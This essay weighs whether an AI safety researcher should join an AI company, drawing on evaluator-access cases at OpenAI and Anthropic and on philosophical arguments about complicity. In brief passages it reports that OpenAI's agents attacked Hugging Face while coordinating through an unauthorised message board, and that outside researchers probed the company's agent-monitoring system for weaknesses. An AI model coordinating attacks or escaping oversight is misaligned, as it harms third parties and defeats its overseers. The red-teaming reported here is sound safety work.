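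There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch tested the released version itself and published a score of about 10%, which shows that it was willing to publish a result that was awkward for its funder. OpenAI's first score could still be accurate, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and may have given it more computing power.

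A contract term caused the harm by stopping a partial insider from revealing who was paying. Readers didn't know about OpenAI's role, so they could not take it into account, and mathematicians could not consider it when deciding whether to help. The tester should therefore insist on being free, from the first day, to name her funders and describe what the company has seen.

### Six days at OpenAI

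OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices and studied how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack.

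They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they noticed gaps in the data, and that OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written about an incomplete record. The extra days were possible because OpenAI agreed to them.

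OpenAI could redact confidential information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They said that no other information important to their conclusions was missing, stood by their findings, and praised the access they eventually received. But they also disclosed that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and redacting.

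That is an unusually frank description of how access can distort advice even when nobody owns shares. The investigators had a well-meant reason to soften their report, since frightening every company away would make future incidents harder to understand. But readers can't tell whether that concern changed the report's tone.

In the online discussion of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes and doesn't need an airline's invitation to do so. They suggested that the law should require such access after serious incidents.

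### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators lasting access of this kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and one idea was for employees to watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently changed.

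A week later the company published its terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

| Level | Access | Publication |
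|---|---|---|
| 1 (includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More internal information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object |
| 3 (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

At the top level, Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can remove information only in narrow categories that both sides know in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team also can't share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the six evaluators from asking most of their own organisation for a second opinion.

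Evaluators' pay varies more than you might expect from their access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, as its *Updates* records.

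Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. It may still do careful work, but an unwelcome report could put that joint business at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

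OpenAI moved more slowly, and in October it was still finalising its contracts with assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But partial insiders had already done useful work there. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

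Evaluators also depend on what staff will tell them. After OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni and two other safety researchers, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders, CNBC reports. An evaluator could therefore get every document she asks for and still not know what worries the company's employees.

### What readers can check

A long METR assessment of Anthropic shows that a partial insider can learn a lot but may be able to publish only a little of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

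METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR says this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that this assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge. His argument may be right, but an outsider can't judge it without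 seeing the details. METR's right to say that Anthropic had removed important evidence was therefore valuable, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

Better access wouldn't solve every problem with these evaluations. Even an honest embedded evaluator who sees everything can be wrong, because test results often fail to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, as researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

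### The need to be invited back

METR has no shares in Anthropic and takes no payment from it, so it lacks two of an employee's strongest reasons for bias. But METR can't do this work unless companies give it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected the project. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

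METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. This could bias a report even if METR never softened its findings. Suppose five companies take part and METR would rate the danger at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90, an average of 54. If the company rated 90 withdraws, the published average is 45, and readers never learn that there was a fifth company.

However, an evaluator can criticise a company in public and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and questions of the staff survey behind it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low,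 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR may be unusually safe from losing access, however. It is the best-known evaluator, it has other funders and works with several companies, and Anthropic would have been embarrassed to drop it after publicly promising independent scrutiny. A lone academic whose next three papers depend on the same company's data has none of these protections. The criticisms were also about Anthropic's reasoning and a warning threshold, and a finding that it should withdraw a profitable model would be much harder for the company to tolerate.

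Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that AI companies choose their evaluators, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. The White House accord that encourages AI companies to choose evaluators is voluntary.

Partial access is probably better for the tester than the job if her project needs only a few things from the company and someone else will pay her. She would still have to limit how much she depends on being invited back. She could ask for a fixed period of access that the company can't shorten because it dislikes her findings, and keep at least one line of research that doesn't need the company's help. She could also follow a rule that applies to US officials and stop evaluating any company with which she is discussing a job. Above all, she should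 keep the right to say publicly that her access has ended and whether she had finished. Without that right, a company could remove her halfway through an investigation, and it would look to outsiders as though she had found nothing worth reporting.

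## Should some offers be refused whatever the benefits?

The tester has been comparing the good she could do in each position with the bias it might cause. Some people think she should rule out certain employers without making that comparison. They think she should refuse to work for a company that is doing something seriously wrong, even if her presence would improve its decisions.

### George and the weapons laboratory

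In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known argument for refusing, using the story of George. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but his poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife works to support them, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that the post would go to someone without these scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The chemist is making the offer partly to keep that person out.

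If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He objected to the idea that George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. If that were true, George would have to give up a conviction he had built his life around as soon as someone keener applied for the post. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and what he most seriously believes.

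Williams thought that George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and that we miss this if we count his distress only as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against the job's benefits. If taking the job really were right, his guilt would be a mistake, and one man's mistaken guilt wouldn't count for much.

Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the benefits. In his other example, soldiers are about to kill twenty captives, and a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot, though he denied it was obvious. If the tester believes AI could kill everyone, she has even more at stake than Jim. But Jim can see exactly whom he would save, while the tester, like George, can only predict that things will go somewhat worse without her.

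The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, grants that Williams may be right about George, but argues that many people who refuse such jobs either have no deep commitment against the work or have misunderstood their own commitment. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving. Similarly, if the tester cares most about preventing a catastrophe, and the job would help her do that, her integrity might be a reason to accept.

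This reply can justify too much. George could also decide that he really cares about having fewer weapons in the world, and then he would have to take the job. People can restate almost any principle as a concern for results, and someone who wants a job has a reason to do so. The tester should therefore look at what she objected to before the offer. If she used to say that nobody should build these models yet, it would be suspicious for her to decide now that she had only ever wanted them built carefully.

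### Complicity

George's integrity concerns his own convictions, but people can also refuse a job because of what they would be helping others to do. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013), which draws partly on experience of providing emergency medical care in conflict zones, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. Their later summary of the same title (2017) distinguishes complicity from taking part in the wrong, which makes a person fully responsible, and from involvement that has no effect, such as pardoning a wrong that is entirely in the past.

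Joseph Reagle's notes on the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, use a bank robbery to illustrate the difference between being a full partner in a wrong and being complicit in it. The lookout and the getaway driver are full partners in the robbery, as are the people holding the guns. Someone who helps plan it but backs out is a full partner in the conspiracy but only complicit in the robbery. In the same way, an engineer who trains a model that nobody should train is a full partner in that wrong, while a researcher who tests it is probably complicit at most.

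Lepora and Goodin argue that the blame for complicity depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for her contribution, how much she contributes and how far she shares the wrongdoer's aims. She can be to blame without sharing those aims, because in their view contributing knowingly is enough. The tester would therefore deserve less blame than a colleague who wanted to win the race to build advanced AI, but she couldn't escape blame by disapproving of the race.

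They also describe a measure of how essential a contribution is, called centrality. It is the proportion of the ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose the tester thinks it would be wrong to release the next model yet, but the company is determined to. There is a 50% chance it would rely on her test results to get the release approved, a 30% chance it would rely on another team's, and a 20% chance it would go ahead without any. Her work is necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is 0.5. If a colleague could have produced the same results half the time, the centrality falls to 0.25.

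But even a central contribution can be justified. Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity remains wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. For example, an aid worker might have to pay an armed group to reach the wounded. This is a high standard, so if the tester could do nearly as much good as an outside evaluator, she would find it hard to justify contributing as an employee.

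She would also contribute her reputation, because officials and job applicants may trust a company more when a respected safety researcher works there, even if its managers ignore her. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and wrote his essay partly to show how limited his endorsement of Anthropic is, but most people who learn where he works will never read it. A famous researcher has more reason to worry about this than an unknown one, and the first few well-known people to join a company probably give it more credibility than the hundredth.

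### If she refuses, someone else may accept

The usual argument against refusing is that it won't prevent the harm, because the company will hire someone else. MacAskill illustrates replaceability with a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the next candidate would have saved nine, so by taking it she saves only one extra life a week.

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. He imagines an altruistic graduate, Sophie, who becomes a petrochemical engineer so that she can donate much of her salary. If she refused, someone else would do the job and the company would emit at least as much carbon dioxide. So her decision leaves nobody worse off, and her donations help others. He argues that even the people whom climate change will hurt most would ask her to accept if they understood this.

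A financial trader who speculates on wheat may harm different people from the ones her replacement would have harmed, so some people may be worse off because she took the job. MacAskill thinks this can still be justified if she doesn't intend the harm and the good she does is much larger. He doubts, for instance, that it would be right to bomb a factory if this killed 100 civilians as a side effect and saved 101 others.

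MacAskill also uses the case of Oskar Schindler, who saved 1,200 Jews with the money he made running factories that supplied the Nazis. Schindler limited the harm by deliberately running the factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. He is a poor model for the tester because she would probably be trying to do her job well, and good safety work may help the company sell its models.

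Even MacAskill rules out working as a hit man, a concentration camp guard or a child trafficker, partly because the moral reasons against such work are so strong. But he sets a much higher threshold for refusing a job than the critics of AI companies do.

### Would the replacement really do the same work?

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, used to make the replaceability argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for sometimes presenting the argument too simply and using it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. If the tester declines, the company might not find anyone else for the post at the same salary. If it does, that person will probably be worse at the job, since the company preferred the tester. She would therefore do more good than her replacement if the work is good, and more harm if it is bad.

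George's case is also unusual because the older chemist wanted to hire him to slow the research down. Employers normally choose the person they expect to help them most, so someone who has just received an offer should doubt that a keener rival was about to get it.

If you take the job, the next candidate can still work elsewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that comparing yourself with your replacement is too simple, because each replacement sets off a chain of others. In its more recent guide, 80,000 Hours adds that AI companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, so another willing worker will increase the total work these companies do.

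Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tester would do 100 units of work a year and the next candidate would do 80. If she refuses, there is a 70% chance that the company hires him and a 30% chance that it leaves the post empty, so it can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 units. If she joins, the company gains 44 units. Suppose also that, if she takes the post he would have had, there is a 50% chance that he fills a vacancy at a rival AI company that would otherwise have stayed empty. This adds another 0.7 × 0.5 × 80 = 28 units. The industry can therefore expect to gain 72 units from her joining, even though someone else would probably have taken her job.

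Those 72 units are a reason to join if the work makes models safer and a reason to refuse if it speeds up a dangerous race, and the calculation doesn't show which. The tester can't claim that anyone could have done the harmful part of her job but only she would have done the good part, unless the two parts are different tasks and she can explain why her replacement would have neglected the good one.

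Another common argument is that if scrupulous people refuse, less scrupulous people will make the decisions. This is plausible when a few people judge the danger and managers listen to them, but much weaker when the company's leaders decide and ignore their safety staff. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. The tester could also ask whether the next candidate has worked on safety, since she has less reason to accept if that person shares her concerns.

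Some people would refuse an offer even if they were sure that someone else would do the same harm. 80,000 Hours gives the example that it would be wrong for you to shoot someone even if a hit man were just about to shoot them. MacAskill himself became more cautious, concluding in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) that a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if its benefits seem greater than the harm.

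### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat's refusal depended on facts that changed while he was doing the work. Rotblat was a Polish-born physicist who researched the atomic bomb in England and then joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build one. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he never meant them to drop it, even on Germany.

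In an interview with the National Security Archive, Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the Manhattan Project, said he saw early on that Germany would probably lose the war before the bomb was ready. He was unhappy about the work but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

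According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement, the authorities suspected Rotblat of spying, his belongings disappeared on the train journey home, and he could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. So his departure couldn't persuade anyone to follow him, and the project tested its first bomb about seven months later. If his aim was to stop the bomb, leaving failed, but it did end his own part in building it. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

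Rotblat's decision depended on the benefits. He took part while he thought the work might prevent something worse, and left when he learned that it couldn't. But he stayed for some time in case the Germans found a shortcut, although he already thought his reason for taking part was weak. Most of his colleagues stayed on. Many of them may have had other reasons, such as the war against Japan, but people can easily find new reasons to continue work they are already doing.

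Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the only good argument for a company to try to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is that someone else may do it anyway. Rotblat could learn that the German project had ended, but a new AI rival could always appear among the many that exist, so a researcher who relies on this argument may never learn that it no longer holds. She could give it an end point, as Rotblat's had, by naming an event after which she would stop relying on it, such as an agreement among the leading companies that outsiders could verify.

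### Do safety staff lend cover?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told everyone at the leading AI companies to quit (*Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, 2025). She argued that one worried person can't steer a company with a thousand employees and duties to its investors, and that the company influences the person instead. She also thought that safety teams had made OpenAI and Anthropic look like allies to people worried about AI, even though the teams could not stop the companies from building larger models.

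But she thought the worst harm happened outside the companies. People who work there, or who hope to, or whose friends do, stop speaking publicly about the danger. She would rather they told the public that it is unacceptable to keep training bigger models before anyone knows they will be safe.

Remmelt Ellen raised a related complaint with 80,000 Hours about its job board, which listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to work on safety. He feared the companies would use their safety research to avoid stricter rules and to attract idealistic engineers, many of whom would end up making the models more powerful. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had flagged but kept most of the others. When a commenter asked whether he wanted the companies to do no safety work, he said he would support work that narrowed what their products were for. He objected to what he called ceremonial roles,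 and would rather the companies openly admitted they were being reckless.

The commenter thought that even a ceremonial role might do some good. Engineers may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who worries about it, and safety staff can leave a written record of their warnings. Ellen conceded that having safety staff there might be worthwhile if some of them blew the whistle, but Joe Rogero doubts that plan would work.

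Nobody seems to have measured how much cover safety staff provide. Companies do advertise their safety work, but it's hard to tell whether officials would regulate them more strictly without it. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which supports Elmore's claim that the company could do without such teams. It also suggests that the cover wasn't worth much to OpenAI by then. Safety teams may have mattered more to the companies' reputations when the companies were small and needed trust.

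Several people disagreed with Elmore in the comments. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought her advice was overstated and probably harmful, and said that, in his experience, people at these companies don't inevitably become corrupt. He also said that company research can carry more weight in public debate than the same work by unknown outsiders. He thought her argument showed at most that some people should keep their distance, which is easier to defend than telling everyone to quit.

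Despite her title, Elmore doesn't think these jobs were always wrong. In 2016 she favoured putting safety researchers into OpenAI. She changed her mind around the time ChatGPT appeared, when the companies had a valuable product and were clearly racing. Like Rotblat, she thinks the facts that once justified the work have changed.

### Carlsmith's reply and what divides them

Carlsmith agrees with the critics that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, by default, to add to its harm. But he argues that a particular job can do enough good to outweigh that harm. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers more harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to work there.

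Carlsmith and the critics disagree partly about whether the institution's main effect is harmful. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he'd like to be. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without it, but admits that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also distrusts any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple it. This is an important concession, because dropping out of the race would be that kind of decision.

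They also disagree about whether a safety role contributes to the harm. 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at these companies, including sales and recruitment, mainly speed up AI development, but that some safety and security jobs reduce the danger even at a company that does harm overall. Safety work can also speed up development. For example, researchers have used human feedback to make models easier to control, but this also made the models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. The tester is restraining the company if it sometimes delays a release because of her results, but she is mostly helping it sell the model if it always releases on schedule and quotes her report in the announcement.

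Whether to refuse an offer also depends on whether consequences are all that matter. Carlsmith doesn't think they are, and says he has a fairly strong intuition that some of these jobs are morally permissible as well as beneficial. This is the weakest part of his reply, because he was about to start such a job himself and someone who thinks like George won't share the intuition. Elmore's case against safety jobs is largely about consequences. She thinks that replacing the safety staff would change almost nothing and that they would achieve more by speaking out. Better evidence about what safety staff achieve could therefore bring her and Carlsmith closer to agreement, but it might not change George's mind.

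The tester can decide without fully settling these questions. If she believes the company should not be training its next model, she can rule out a job building it, no matter how much it pays or how much she could donate. A job testing the model is harder to rule out, but if she thinks it would make her complicit, its benefits have to be clearly larger than those of her alternatives. In the earlier invented comparison with partial access, the job's advantage would disappear if her bias were about two points worse, so that advantage is a weak reason to contribute to something she believes is wrong.

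## Which rules of thumb hold up?

The tester can't calculate whether to take the job, because she doesn't know how much her access would be worth or how much the job would bias her, but she could follow some simple rules instead. Some of the nine rules here come from people who give career advice, and the others are inferences from the experiments and cases in earlier sections. Nobody has compared the careers of people who did and didn't follow these rules, so the case for each rule depends on how common a mistake it prevents and how much harm it does in situations it doesn't fit.

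### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours' guide to working at AI companies gives some of the fullest advice on this decision, and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours wrote the guide in June 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024, a few months after OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team. It also ran three surveys of people it considers experts.

80,000 Hours says that AI company jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research and protecting models from theft, are often very good opportunities. It advises against most other jobs at these companies unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that could transform the world, as long as nobody knows how to build such AI safely. Training ever larger models probably speeds up progress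 most, and building applications on finished models speeds it up less. 80,000 Hours allows exceptions because slower progress now might lead to a more sudden jump later, once more computing power is available, and because a careful company might need to move fast to stay ahead of reckless ones.

It also describes these jobs as suited to people who understand the risks, question the effects of their own work, are prepared to leave, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. An applicant is a poor judge of the last trait in herself. The negotiating agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments badly underestimated their own bias, and someone who wants the job will probably decide she is unusually independent.

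Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who gave feedback on the guide, returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He still called the choice complicated, but he warned more directly about motives. He thinks people who conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well should question that conclusion because it is so convenient. He also wants them to have a concrete strategy and a reason it has to happen inside the company.

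Todd thinks people disagree about these jobs largely because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which no rule of thumb will settle. Those who consider safety research hopeless see a long pause in AI development as the only option, and company jobs don't help bring one about. Those who expect AI to arrive anyway and think humanity will probably survive it are much keener on safety jobs.

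80,000 Hours' judgements of particular companies have gone out of date faster than its general advice. In 2024 it described Meta as the only leading company that had not expressed concern about catastrophic risks. By July 2026, Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the letter asking for tools to slow AI development. The signature is weak evidence of how Meta behaves, but an applicant relying on the 2024 description would be using old information.

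### Judge the role before the institution

This rule comes from 80,000 Hours, which points out that two jobs at the same company can have very different effects. It guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful even if the company is irresponsible, but doesn't think the same of communications work. The rule prevents an applicant from choosing an employer she admires without paying enough attention to what she would do there. Without it, someone impressed by a company's safety research might take a sales job and think of it as safety work.

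The rule would have misled someone who joined OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023. Few safety jobs could have looked better on paper, but the team reportedly never got close to the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

The tester should judge the role first, then list everything the role requires from people outside her team, such as data, computing power, permission to publish or a decision to delay a release. The institution matters more as that list gets longer.

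Roles can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles. The tester should ask for her duties in writing and consider the job she is likely to have in two years as well as the one on offer.

### Take the post only if it is worth having should you change nobody's mind

80,000 Hours recommends a milder version of this rule. It says the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, but can be a bonus. The stricter rule is inferred from accounts of insiders who argued well and lost.

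Influence is the easiest benefit to exaggerate, because nobody can check a forecast of it. To apply the rule, the tester can imagine that her managers thank her for every report but release every model on schedule anyway. She might still have developed a test that other companies can use, published some measurements, or learned things that would make her more useful to a government later. If she can think of no benefit except the salary, she should decline. The rule also makes the effectiveness trap less dangerous, since someone who never counted on influence has less reason to stay silent to keep it.

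This rule of thumb works badly for jobs that consist of persuading people. Geoffrey Irving spent some of his first days at the UK's AI Security Institute correcting the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments. That work would have achieved nothing if officials had ignored him, but it could still have been a good reason to take the post. Todd also argues that an organisation with very little safety work may have easy improvements available, so the first few people to push for them could do a lot of good even if the organisation remains far from safe.

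For an advisory post, the tester could require evidence instead of following the rule. She should be able to name a decision she hopes to affect, the person who will make it, and a time when that person changed plans on someone's advice.

### Write down your views and leaving conditions before you learn the pay

Todd suggests promising friends in writing what you will do if certain things happen, because standards can slip gradually without anyone noticing. The advice to do this before learning the pay is an inference from experiments on the order in which people receive information.

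*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reports experiments in which more than 9,000 people acted as advisers. Most recommended one of two products to a stranger. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or a bad version, with a 40% chance. Each adviser saw the result of one random draw from product B, which was a clue to its quality, and usually earned a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular product. Often, this was the product that looked worse given the clue.

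In the first experiment, the researchers randomized whether advisers saw the clue or the commission first. When the two conflicted, 79% of advisers who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the clue first. The order made no clear difference when the clue and the commission agreed. *Bribing the Self* found the same pattern.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let advisers choose whether to see the clue or their commission first. The choices suggest that many people know a stake could bias them. When the choice was free, 55% of people who said they worked in finance or law chose to see the clue first, as did 45% of a general online sample. When the researchers charged a third of the commission for one of the orders, 30% of advisers would pay to see the clue first, but 41% would pay to see the commission first.

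Wanting to judge fairly was not enough to protect advisers from bias. The researchers gave some advisers the order they hadn't chosen. Among those who asked to see the clue before the commission, advisers who were shown the commission first were about 9 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than advisers who were shown the clue first. The advisers who were denied the clue first gave about as much self-serving advice as those who asked for the commission first but were shown the clue first.

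In another test, advisers who saw the clue and the commission on the same screen behaved like those who saw the commission first. A job offer letter that describes both the duties and the salary may have the same effect. The tester should therefore write her conditions before she applies, especially since she can easily find out roughly what AI companies pay.

These experiments lasted a few minutes and usually involved cents, although the effect of the order didn't clearly change when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100. The protection was also only partial, since most advisers with a conflict still recommended the product that paid them even when they had seen the clue first.

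A written condition can fail because it is too vague. A member of the superalignment team who had promised to leave if the team didn't get its 20% of computing power would have had trouble telling when OpenAI had fallen short, because nobody had said how to calculate the 20%. A precise condition can still be wrong. If the tester writes that she will leave when the company trains a model above a certain size, she may later learn that size is a poor guide to danger. She should write the reason next to each condition, so that if she later wants to change one, she can tell whether she is correcting a mistake or making an excuse.

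### Choose the least dependent position that gives the access you need

This rule is an inference from what partial insiders have achieved and from the evidence that having a stake in an outcome biases judgement. It prevents a researcher from giving up independence for access that her project doesn't require. Todd's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped pioneer AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Redwood did this without being part of an AI company, though it has also worked with Anthropic.

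It is hard to know what access you need. The academics who studied Facebook and Instagram in 2020 may not have known about Meta's temporary measures against harmful content, but an employee on the right team would have. A researcher who chooses the most independent position can therefore miss a fact that changes the meaning of her results and never find out.

People can also stretch the word "need". Someone who wants a job at an AI company will probably conclude that her project requires everything an employee gets. The tester should list the access she needs before she knows who is offering what, and ask another researcher which items she could do without. She should also count every kind of dependence, because a contractor with no salary or shares may still depend on the company for data and her next contract.

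### Be able to afford to leave

80,000 Hours advises people to be ready to quit, both financially and psychologically, and to keep checking that they still are. The rule prevents the need for pay from keeping a person silent or in the job too long.

The tester can measure part of this by counting how many months she could live on her savings if she lost her salary and her shares were worth nothing. If she has $60,000 in savings and spends $5,000 a month, she could live on it for a year. If she gets a raise and starts spending $10,000 a month, the same $60,000 lasts six months. So a higher salary makes leaving easier only if she saves enough of it.

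But James Thomson saw the effectiveness trap in officials who had wealth and secure reputations and could have afforded to resign. A person with money has one less reason to stay, but she may become too confident that nothing else is holding her back. She may find it hard to give up her colleagues, her status or the feeling of being close to important events. This is why 80,000 Hours tells people to keep friends and intellectual influences outside the company.

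If everyone followed the rule strictly, these posts would go mostly to people with savings and no dependants, which would also be a selection effect. Someone without savings could still follow it, for example by taking leave from a university that will hold her job open.

### Ask who has published an unwelcome result there and kept the post

This rule is an inference from cases such as that of David Nutt, an adviser who learned the limits of his freedom by losing his position. It keeps applicants from relying on an untested promise of openness. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests looking at actions that required sacrifice instead of statements, and warns that current employees give a biased picture because companies select people who believe in their decisions. Todd also suggests checking whether a company kept its commitments and made the hard choice in specific cases.

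The tester should ask how much the result harmed the institution and whether anyone tried to change it before publication. The tester should also ask whether the author still has the same access, because someone who keeps her salary but loses her data has not really kept the post.

A record of keeping people who publish unwelcome results is weaker evidence of an institution's tolerance than it appears. An institution that sidelines one in three such people still has about a 30% chance of keeping the first three in their posts (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). A new institution may have no cases at all, and researchers at an older one may have learned not to propose studies that could embarrass it.

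An adviser may also keep a post without changing what happens. George Ball kept his while arguing against the Vietnam War, but the war escalated. The rule helps the tester judge whether she could speak, but she needs other evidence to judge whether anyone would act on what she said.

### Have someone with no stake check the decision

80,000 Hours recommends discussing the decision with others, and Todd recommends cultivating close friends who are willing to call you out. He warns that most people won't, because they want to keep the relationship friendly. Consulting others guards against self-serving estimates that the person deciding can't detect.

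Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found some support for it. They asked other participants to choose whether an adviser would see the clue or the commission first. Participants who earned money when the client got good advice were more likely to choose the clue than those who earned money when the adviser recommended the product that paid the commission. So people can often tell what will bias someone else, but those who share the adviser's stake may use that knowledge to help him give biased advice. A colleague who works at the company, and whose shares might gain value from the tester's reputation, is therefore the wrong person to ask.

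People with no stake are hard to find. The guide from 80,000 Hours links to an article by Holden Karnofsky about what AI companies can do to reduce risks. The guide discloses that Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but an applicant who consulted 80,000 Hours, a friend at Anthropic and a researcher backed by the same funder would not have three independent opinions.

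She could also keep asking people until someone agrees with her. If each person independently has a 40% chance of approving, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the first three will. She should choose her reviewers before she asks any of them.

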